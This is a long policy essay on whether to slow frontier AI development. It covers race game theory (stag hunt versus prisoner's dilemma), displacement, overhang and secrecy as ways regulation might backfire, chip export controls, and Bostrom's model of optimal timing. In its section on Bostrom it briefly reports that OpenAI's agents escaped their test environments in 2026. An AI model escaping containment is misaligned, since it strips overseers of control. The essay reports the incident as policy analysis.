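Barnett and colleagues concede most of what advocates of pacing want on timing. Their Mechanize essay accepts that humanity may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and denies only that humanity can forgo it. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research, and nothing in the essay suggests that he can't. Barnett and colleagues would still think the delay a mistake, because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and enormous wealth.

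The same capability can also come in more than one form. Household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes this to the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years until it could compete with fossil fuels. Dafoe is more doubtful about this kind of steering, because it requires finding two workable paths and predicting where each leads. Finding even one is hard, since anyone who could do so reliably could build a great business on it. He suspects that people overstate how often history could have taken the other path. Still, he thinks steering is an important idea, and says it could have worked for the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car.

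The premise about the builders worries people on both sides, because a rule that shifts the work to a less careful laboratory would backfire.

### A race or a stag hunt

Talk of a race with China adds the claim that each country does best by rushing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: both players rush, even though both would prefer that neither did. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model for the race.

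In his example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The choices can be compared by scoring extinction as 0, a future led by your own country as 1, and the shared future that follows mutual restraint as *s*.

Suppose first that your rival holds back. Rushing gives you a 50 percent chance of a future worth 1, so its expected value is 0.5. Holding back gives you a 90 percent chance of the shared future, so its expected value is 0.9*s*. Holding back is the better choice when *s* is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

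If your rival rushes, rushing becomes your better choice too. If you hold back, your rival builds first, and you have a 40 percent chance of surviving into a future it leads. If you rush, you might build first, with better odds of survival and a future you prefer.

Your best move is to do whatever your rival does. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. There are two stable outcomes, a good one in which both hunt the stag and a bad one in which both hunt hares. To reach the good one, the players need confidence in each other more than a way to punish cheating.

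To put numbers in every box, suppose that a future led by your rival scores 0.5, that the shared future lies halfway between the two victories at 0.75, and that two countries that both rush have an even chance of finishing first. Your scores are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With these scores, you should hold back if you think there is more than about a 46 percent chance that your rival will.

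Whether to rush depends largely on how bad losing would be. If a shared future is always valued halfway between the two sides' victories, *s* exceeds 5/9 only when a rival's victory scores more than 1/9. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction should therefore rush even if China holds back, so for that person the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Two rushed projects might also be more dangerous than one. The score of 0.35 assumes that only the first system matters. If both countries finish and their failures are independent, humanity survives only if both systems are safe, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. Rushing against a rival who rushes then scores 0.15, less than the 0.20 for standing aside, so holding back is better whatever the rival does. Carlsmith raises this possibility too. Full independence seems unlikely, because both countries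 would probably use similar methods and make similar mistakes.

Carlsmith says none of this is new and refers readers on arms races to Katja Grace, an AI researcher who argued in 2022 against assuming that AI development is one. Grace starts with an ordinary arms race in which a side loses one unit by building weapons and takes ten from the other side if it has more weapons, so each side is better off building whatever the other does. She then changes the rules so that both sides lose everything if either builds, which removes any reason to build. When she sets the chance of destruction at 50 percent, each side should copy the other, as in Carlsmith's example. Her figures imply that the arms race becomes this kind of game, called a stag hunt, once that chance passes 45 percent, and that neither side should build at all once it passes 90 percent.

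Grace made these figures up to show that the best strategy depends on the odds, so people should consider those odds before assuming they are in a race. She also built models in which one side's safety research helps the other. In one, which she thought most people would take for a race, the best strategy was to go as slowly as possible, because the research brought the rival halfway to safety. She thought that if AI were plainly deadly to whoever built it, countries might hardly need a treaty, because they would already have reason not to build it.

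### When one side sees no danger

Carlsmith's example assumes that both countries fear extinction. Suppose instead that your rival thinks the risk is zero, and values its own victory at 1, a shared future at 0.75 and your victory at 0.5. If you hold back, it gets 1 by rushing and 0.75 by holding back. If you rush, it gets an even chance of 1 or 0.5 by rushing too, which averages 0.75, and only 0.5 by holding back. It therefore does better by rushing whatever you do. Once you know this, your best response is to rush too, and your score falls from 0.675 to 0.35 even though your own fear of AI hasn't changed.

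A treaty might not help, because your rival expects an average of 0.75 from either a race or mutual restraint, so it gains nothing by signing. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players want a binding agreement. If your rival thinks it is ahead, or dislikes waiting for the benefits of AI, it will refuse. Carlsmith makes the same point without the numbers, and considers this situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

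A rival's leader could believe that rushing carries a one-in-four chance of killing everyone and still want to rush. Suppose the rival agrees with Carlsmith's figures that mutual restraint would cut the risk by four fifths, but starts from a lower estimate of the risk. It will rush against a country that holds back if it puts the chance of extinction from rushing below about 29 percent.

For this reason, Trump's dismissal of the danger in September may matter more than anything he said about China. A president who distrusts Beijing still has something to gain from an agreement if he fears AI, but little reason to negotiate if he doesn't. People who want a slowdown would first have to change his mind about the danger, which serious incidents or worrying test results could help them do. If none appear, the skeptic may have been right, and racing was less reckless than it looked. Carlsmith offers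 his 50 and 60 percent as an illustration, not a forecast.

### The determinists' best reply

Grace also argued that people give up valuable technologies all the time. Barnett and colleagues respond to the two examples they consider most awkward, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric plants are close substitutes at nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Cloning has no close substitute either, but it would take decades or even centuries to give a country much of an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one human generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They think AI will offer such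 advantages because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

This argument is much better than the one about the stream because it explains why some restrictions last and predicts which ones won't. Drago objects that it is still unfalsifiable, because a determinist can say afterward that any technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage. That danger is real, but a historian can avoid it by asking what generals, officials and investors thought a technology was worth before they knew whether anyone would build it.

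Determinists could also object that nobody builds superintelligence in a single step. Companies release a slightly better model, make money from it, and usually nothing terrible happens. If there is a threshold beyond which AI becomes deadly, nobody knows where it is, and every step short of it is profitable. A determinist could accept Carlsmith's numbers for the final step and still expect competition to push everyone up to it.

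However, winning matters less when progress is gradual. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that being first to develop electricity, the automobile or the computer made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either has the bomb or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country that falls behind has a slightly worse version, unless AI improves itself so fast that a few months' lead becomes decisive. In that case its makers would have no time to correct it between versions, and alignment would matter more than ever. He complains that people treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a decisive one when discussing China.

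Alexander doubted that such a takeoff would happen, because compute was so often the limiting resource. His doubt looks weaker after METR's finding about Anthropic, although nearly doubling the pace of progress is still far from the overnight jump he had in mind. His complaint also creates a problem for the determinists' rule, because the pressure to build AI is hardest to resist when the advantages are quick and overwhelming, which is also when he expects the builders to lose control.

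### Inevitability in the Senate

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes about fifteen hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are advancing the nation's values by building it. By one count in the study, ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, though the study elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21.

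William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause some experts had requested, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

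Leach argues that senators took these ideas from industry. The quotations are weak evidence for that, because Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Blumenthal made his remark at the second, both before Dally used the metaphor at the third. Sam Altman testified at the first hearing, but Leach acknowledges that he never called AI inevitable outright and finds the assumption implicit in what he said. The study also presents representative passages instead of counting how often each idea came up. It is good evidence that people at the hearings shared the idea, but weaker evidence about where they got it.

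The speakers also meant different things. Dally was talking about software that people had already published. Training a frontier model also takes enormous numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, and Dally's employer designs the leading chips. Carlsmith thinks this dependence on chips gives governments significant leverage. Blumenthal was predicting that nobody would adopt a pause, not that a pause would fail if somebody did. His comparison to a gold rush is a better argument for regulating AI than for leaving it alone.

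### How the belief can fulfill itself

As chair of the relevant subcommittee, Blumenthal was in an unusual position to make his own forecast come true. A chair who expects a proposed pause to fail has little reason to write the bill, and without a bill there will be no pause. Engineers can have a similar effect. If enough of them take a job because they believe somebody else would do the work anyway, the company that hires them moves faster. MIT Technology Review suggests that ordinary people find some comfort in thinking the future is already settled, so the belief may spread even where nobody profits from it.

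The effect between rival countries follows from the stag hunt. With the scores in the table above, a government should hold back if it sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If it becomes convinced that the chance is only 30 percent, it should rush, although neither the technology nor the rival has changed. The rival sees it rushing and follows. Carlsmith warns that "prophecies here can be self-fulfilling" for this reason. Two governments that both preferred restraint might produce a race by misjudging each other, and afterward the race will look like proof that nobody could have stopped it.

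The pessimist is sometimes right. A rival who thinks that AI is harmless, or that losing is as bad as extinction, will rush regardless of what anyone expects. Trusting such a rival means holding back alone, which earns the lowest score in the table. Dafoe gives a similar answer to critics who say that talk of inevitability robs people of their agency. He argues that people who want to change history need to know where the system will resist change, or they will waste their effort there.

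A government that doesn't trust its rival to slow down can still try to find out whether it would. Carlsmith recommends credibly signaling a willingness to hold back if the other side does, which makes cooperation more likely where it is possible. This offer commits a government to slowing down only if its rival does too, so it risks much less than slowing down first. But a government that is already sure its rival will refuse has no reason to make the offer.

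## The argument that regulation makes the danger worse

A country that holds back while its rival rushes gets the worst payoff in the stag hunt, but the world as a whole may be no worse off than if both had rushed. The backfire argument depends on the stronger claim that a rule adds more danger than it removes.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose set out most of the mechanisms that people still cite. Belrose expected a pause in Western countries to push work abroad and underground, and expected AI to advance suddenly once the pause ended. Belrose also thought alignment research would stall if researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 and weaker models. That worry made more sense in 2023 than it does now, because newer models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

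### Displacement

Displacement is the movement of a restricted activity to another country, firm or hidden site. Suppose a rule removes an amount *A* of risky activity, a share *L* of it reappears elsewhere, and each displaced unit is *k* times as dangerous as the original. The rule then takes away *A* units of danger and adds *kLA*, so the net change in risk is

−*A*(1 − *kL*)

The rule backfires only if *kL* is greater than 1. If 40 percent of the activity reappears elsewhere and is twice as dangerous there, *kL* is 0.8, and total risk still falls by 20 percent of the risk the rule originally removed. If the displaced activity is three times as dangerous, *kL* is 1.2, and total risk rises by 20 percent of that amount. If only a tenth of the activity reappears, it has to be more than ten times as dangerous for the rule to backfire.

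*L* covers only activity that happens because of the rule. Chinese laboratories would train frontier models with or without an American law, so that work doesn't count. Belrose expected a pause to cause extra activity, as the least safety-conscious researchers joined laboratories based in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely from home, and those countries' governments spent more on AI while they had a chance to get ahead. The claim that China will carry on regardless doesn't show that a rule backfires, unless the rule would also lead China to do more or take less care.

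*L* could even be negative. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distill, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. If every ten units of activity removed in America also removed one in China, the response in China would make the rule more effective. *America First*, an August 2026 newsletter essay, also argues that pacing American capabilities would probably slow open models elsewhere. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether China depends so heavily on American work, since researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and laboratories everywhere distill one another's models. If that is right, *L* is probably closer to zero.

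People who worry about displacement often assume that *k* is large without giving a value. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your own country wins and 60 percent if its rival does, so *k* is only 1.2. At that value, more than five sixths of the activity would have to move before the rule backfired. But the formula adds up danger unit by unit, which suits cyberattacks better than a race that one breakthrough could decide. In such a race, *L* is better understood as the chance that the rival builds the technology only because you stopped.

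Customers can switch to foreign models, just as laboratories can relocate. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use Chinese open-weight models, according to a congressional report described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. A rule that made American models more expensive or delayed their release might lead more customers to switch. But these companies switched when there was hardly any federal AI safety law, so regulation can't be the main reason they did. Their choice shows that customers have an alternative, but not how many more would take it after a new rule.

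The displaced use would also involve somewhat less capable AI, which lowers *k*. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards, which raises *k*.

### What chip controls did in China

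The most direct evidence about displacement in AI comes from American export controls on chips. In 2022, the United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China on national security grounds. The controls are therefore a good test of whether a restriction can keep computing power from its target, but they provide only indirect evidence about whether restrictions make AI safer.

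Chinese companies responded by renting computing power in other countries. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to these companies comes from data centers abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this rented capacity to nearly triple during 2027, from the equivalent of about one million of Nvidia's H100 chips to 2.8 million.

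In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route, saying it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the chip controls (BIS 2026). Data centers abroad now need a license to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS extended its licensing of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared diversion. So displacement weakened the controls for about four years, but regulators could see where the work had gone and eventually extended the controls to cover it.

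On one reading, the controls have worked. China's top chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company could scale back its long-term data center plans. CEPA's August 2026 article *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* notes that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, can still produce only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can. Anthropic shares this view of chips in a policy paper on the American lead in 2028, and wants tighter controls.

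The other reading is that the controls hurried China into building a chip industry that Washington cannot restrict. Nvidia's chief executive told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues puts its share in 2025 at 55 percent, and by June 2026 Huawei and other local companies had overtaken it. When Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing had already started steering buyers toward domestic chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was trying to localize nearly every major part of its chip supply chain. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* (Cao, 2026) describes Chinese companies turning from Nvidia's general-purpose chips to custom ones. Brookings'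 *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that the shortage also pushed Chinese laboratories to get more out of the computing power they had. Critics had long made similar complaints about American export rules for satellites and encryption.

Market share is a poor guide to supply, though, because Huawei can lead the market even when everyone is short of chips. Beijing has also made the shortage worse by withholding approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s. This complicates the first reading, because part of the shortage was China's choice. It is also the best evidence for the second, because a government that turns away chips its companies badly need is presumably planning to do without American ones. But China has been pursuing self-reliance for years, and nobody knows how far it would have gone without the controls.

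Both readings can be right for different periods. If Chinese factories need several years to fill the gap, the controls help an American slowdown of a year or two, because Chinese laboratories have less spare capacity to take up displaced work. The controls help much less with a restriction that must last decades, and they may make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks conflict with China and disrupts progress toward a global framework for AI safety.

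### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump afterward. It would develop in roughly this way:

1. A rule stops developers from training models above a certain size or capability.
2. Chipmakers keep improving and selling chips, which have many other uses.
3. Researchers keep finding better training methods, unless the rule covers research too.
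4. The gap widens between the models that the rule permits and the models that developers could train.
5. The rule ends, and developers cross the gap in one or two training runs, skipping the models they would otherwise have built along the way.

Belrose concentrated on hardware. The computing power a dollar bought had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. But the 2023 open letter asked for only a six-month pause, over which the same rate gives a gain of 15 percent.

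The number of chips now matters more than their price. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate during a one-year halt, the world would have roughly two and a half times as much AI computing power at the end as at the start. But sales would probably grow more slowly, because training frontier models is one of the main reasons to buy the chips.

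Even a large overhang mostly lets developers catch up with where they would have been without the rule, and need not take them further. The danger is that they catch up quickly, which leaves people less time to notice a problem in one model before they build the next. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind, and so expects the harm from a halt to outweigh the benefit of the extra research time. Someone who thinks alignment researchers mainly need time could accept every step in the list and still want the halt.

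The jump also depends on the rule ending all at once. Belrose doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out, especially with countries outside the pause catching up. He thinks even a careful one would let developers gain hardware faster than they would have without a pause. Carlsmith prefers to avoid a single pause. He describes an arrangement in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new stage, so the restrictions would not all lift at once. Amodei's capability thresholds work similarly.

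Pacing can create an overhang too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. The paper estimates that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power. The company would still own the chips, so it could more than triple its research computing on the day the cap ended.

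### When algorithms drive progress

Belrose's version of the argument was based on chips, but better algorithms now account for much of the progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts many benchmarks on a single scale and separates the effect of better software from that of more computing power. It finds that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

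A halt on large training runs that allowed research to continue could create a bigger overhang than Belrose described. After a year, developers would have 2.5 times as many chips, and their methods would be six times as efficient, for a combined 15-fold gain. This is close to the 16-fold gain that Belrose expected from hardware in a decade.

That figure assumes that research continues at full speed, but it might slow down, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If labor stays the same, halving research compute slows software progress by about 27 percent. Tadepalli also argues that, after accounting for the likely growth in Anthropic's research compute, AI itself explains less than half of the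 company's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent. He concludes that this favors rules restricting research compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar result in a model where spending on compute also produces better algorithms. When growth in compute slows, so does growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Their model assumes that runaway software self-improvement can't happen without more hardware, so the result isn't evidence against that possibility.

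The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a rule that limits only the size of training runs, and weaker against one that also limits research compute or capability itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on capability, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly pretrained model compresses text. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A better algorithm would bring a company closer to the limit just as more chips would. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

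### Secrecy

Some displaced work might go into hiding. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear in countries that paused, rent computing power elsewhere, and care less about safety than legal ones. *k* would then be high, so the rule could backfire even if only a small share of the work went underground. But *L* should be small at first, because a frontier project needs many chips, a lot of electricity and people who can keep quiet.

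Algorithmic progress makes it easier every year to hide an AI project. Using an older estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a hidden project with a tenth of the leading developer's compute would catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped. Newer estimates give much shorter times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the safety research institute MIRI, gives the highest rates. It measures how quickly developers reach a level that somebody else has already reached.

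| Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times (Carlsmith) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times (MIRI, low) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times (MIRI, high) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

These times are probably too short for a real hidden laboratory, because the rates come from years when a large industry was advancing quickly and sharing many of its ideas. A laboratory working alone with a tenth of the research compute but the same amount of labor would make software progress at only about 36 percent of the normal speed, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. The 1.3 years in the table would then become 3.6. Small laboratories may also benefit less from the best ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, points out that the advantage of the Transformer,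 the design behind today's language models, grows as models get bigger.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, particularly if it tightened the limits as algorithms improved. He is much less hopeful that this would work for decades. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) is more pessimistic and asks whether Anthropic's modest training runs mean that people can already do dangerous work on unmonitored computers. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably took more compute than most.

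Inspections might help, but Carlsmith sees a problem with them too. An international body would need a developer's most sensitive secrets to judge whether that developer's next model was safe. If the inspectors leaked them, any hidden project would speed up, and the pause would have to end sooner. Without inspections, a government could sign a treaty and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

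Secrecy can also be legal. A company that faces tests only when it releases a model can keep the model to itself and use it for research, so the public would see slower progress than the company was making. Regulation can backfire this way only if it covers release but not internal use, and Amodei's proposals cover both.

### Entrenchment

Rules tend to favor large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If audits, reports and lawyers cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a company at New York's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent. Smaller developers might give up or never start, as Sacks fears.

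This is a jeopardy argument unless having fewer companies makes AI itself more dangerous. According to CEPA, technology companies that opposed a ban on open-weight models argued that putting advanced capabilities behind a handful of closed systems creates single points of failure, while open models let outside researchers find weaknesses and build safeguards. A few very large companies might also capture their regulator more easily. But governments can inspect five companies more easily than fifty, and five can more easily agree to slow down. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the main danger is a race between developers or a flaw that insiders have missed.

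There is little evidence from AI so far because the binding laws in California, New York and Illinois are so new. All three focus on large developers, so a small start-up pays little or nothing directly. Their thresholds could even favor newcomers. Belrose predicted that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and California's law defines one as a model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer with good enough algorithms could build a very capable model below that threshold. The law would still cover a large company if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, but it might not cover a smaller rival with an equally capable model.

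### Political backlash

A rule can also backfire by provoking a reaction that leaves people with less protection than before. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht makes this argument against a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 to stop data center construction. He thinks campaigns for pauses and moratoria are likely to be self-defeating even if their supporters are right about the risks. Belrose expected that arguments about when to end a pause would turn into a culture war with almost no connection to safety.

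Voters would notice the drawbacks of a pause before its benefits, since they can't see a disaster that was prevented. But for an unpopular rule to backfire, its opponents would also have to win, and then remove more protection than the rule added or block better rules that would otherwise have passed. The events of September 2026 are slight evidence against such a backlash. The White House accord came about two weeks after Trump ridiculed the calls for a slowdown. Its promises are voluntary and the calls may not have caused them, but the companies ended the month with at least as many commitments as they had at the start.

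Doing nothing can also provoke a backlash. In its August 2026 report on pacing, the Institute for Progress warns that anger over the disruption AI causes could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. It considers this a reason to prepare some policies now. Leicht and the institute both want to avoid a crude ban on data centers. Their main disagreement is whether talk of slowing down makes one more likely.

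## The argument that regulation sacrifices something more valuable

The jeopardy argument is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because people who make it can accept that a rule would make AI safer and object only that it sacrifices too much. Nearly every rule involves some loss, whereas a rule backfires only under special conditions. The critics usually point to the loss of economic growth, political liberty, the American lead over China, or lives that AI-driven medicine would save.

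### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive should want to wait for a technology that might prevent most of those deaths but might also kill everyone. He compares these people to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. A better surgeon may become available, but the disease could kill the patient first.

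His simplest model offers only two choices, building superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

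This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The limit is so high because 1,400 years is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Amodei's plan would delay superintelligence without ruling it out, so the more useful question is whether to wait another year. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch now, *d* the amount by which a year of safety work would lower it, and *m* the share of people who would die during that year. With an immediate launch, a person alive today has a 1 − *p* chance of reaching the long life. With a launch a year later, that person must first survive the year, so the chance is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting gives better odds when

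*d* > *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*)

Because *m* is small, the right-hand side is very close to *m*(1 − *p*), the death rate times the chance of success.

Carlsmith puts *m* at 0.75 percent, based on roughly 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If the initial risk is 20 percent, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 19.4 percent. Counting lives gives the same answer. During the delay, 60 million people die whom a launch would have had an 80 percent chance of saving, a loss of 48 million lives on average. Lowering the risk by 0.6 points saves an average of 0.6 percent of 8 billion people, which is also 48 million. A 90-day delay breaks even at a reduction of about 0.15 points.

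This calculation assumes that a successful launch would end nearly all deaths immediately, that nothing else would save those people in the meantime, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If superintelligence could prevent only half the deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.3 points. The break-even point would rise if the world became more dangerous during the wait, perhaps because weaker AI helped people make biological weapons.

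Bostrom uses a much higher death rate of 2.5 percent, which is 1 divided by the 40 years he thinks people have left. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, supports Carlsmith's view. The rates differ because many people now alive are young and will die decades from now. The lower rate suits a short delay but is too low for a long one, during which those people would grow old.

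An appendix to Bostrom's paper gives a formula for the best delay, *t*, when the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, and *n* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If *t* is zero or negative, people should launch immediately. The choice of death rate makes a big difference to the results:

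| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One tenth | None | None |
| 20% | One tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | One half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | One tenth | 9 years | 20 years |

The longest delays in the right-hand column are exaggerated, because a constant death rate of 0.75 percent wrongly implies that people would live another 133 years on average. Still, Bostrom's preference for short delays depends a good deal on assuming a death rate about three times today's.

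In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the actual system to study, then slows as they run out of easy problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This counts against slowing down now, but it fits fairly well with Amodei's capability thresholds, which would hold a company back once its models became dangerous. The plan also requires developers to contain a finished system while they study it, but OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*).

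Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is better to reach the dangerous stage sooner than developers otherwise would. But Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm that he doesn't model.

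### Counting future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. According to a note in the forum version, he had also planned to consider the survival of humanity but left that for later work.

For people who are not yet born, a year's delay does very little harm as long as humanity survives it. The main danger is that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization during the wait. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1 percent a year. Using it in place of the death rate lowers the break-even point from 0.6 to 0.08 percentage points when the initial risk from AI is 20 percent. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily reduce the risk from AI by that much each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

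Even on this view, waiting has a downside. Once the risk from AI has fallen to 1 percent, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it removes about a tenth of the remaining danger. Carlsmith therefore criticizes people who would keep restrictions in place until someone formally proves AI safe.

Most people probably hold a view somewhere between these two. They would like to live longer, but they also care about their children and would mind if humanity ended. Carlsmith points out that if Bostrom's model captured what people want, they would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they aren't. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, because they can't wait for better odds.

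Slowing frontier research need not slow medicine by the same amount. Drug companies could keep using existing models, and Carlsmith expects narrower AI systems to provide some of the benefits of superintelligence, though fewer than advocates of those systems hope. Waiting would also do less harm if doctors learned to slow aging by other means. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that a treatment will arrive within five years and cut age-related decline by 90 percent. They would then lose less from a 50-year delay than they would from a 10-year delay at today's death rates.

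### Economic growth

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A halt would put much of that investment at risk. Bostrom worries that a recession could follow, and that people who had lost hope of a richer future would fight harder over what they had.

Lost growth, however, is easier to make up than lost lives. Suppose an economy would grow by 10 percent a year with advanced AI and 2 percent without it. A one-year delay would leave it about 7 percent smaller than without the delay, and people would reach any given income about nine and a half months later. That is a large loss when it affects the whole world, but far smaller than extinction.

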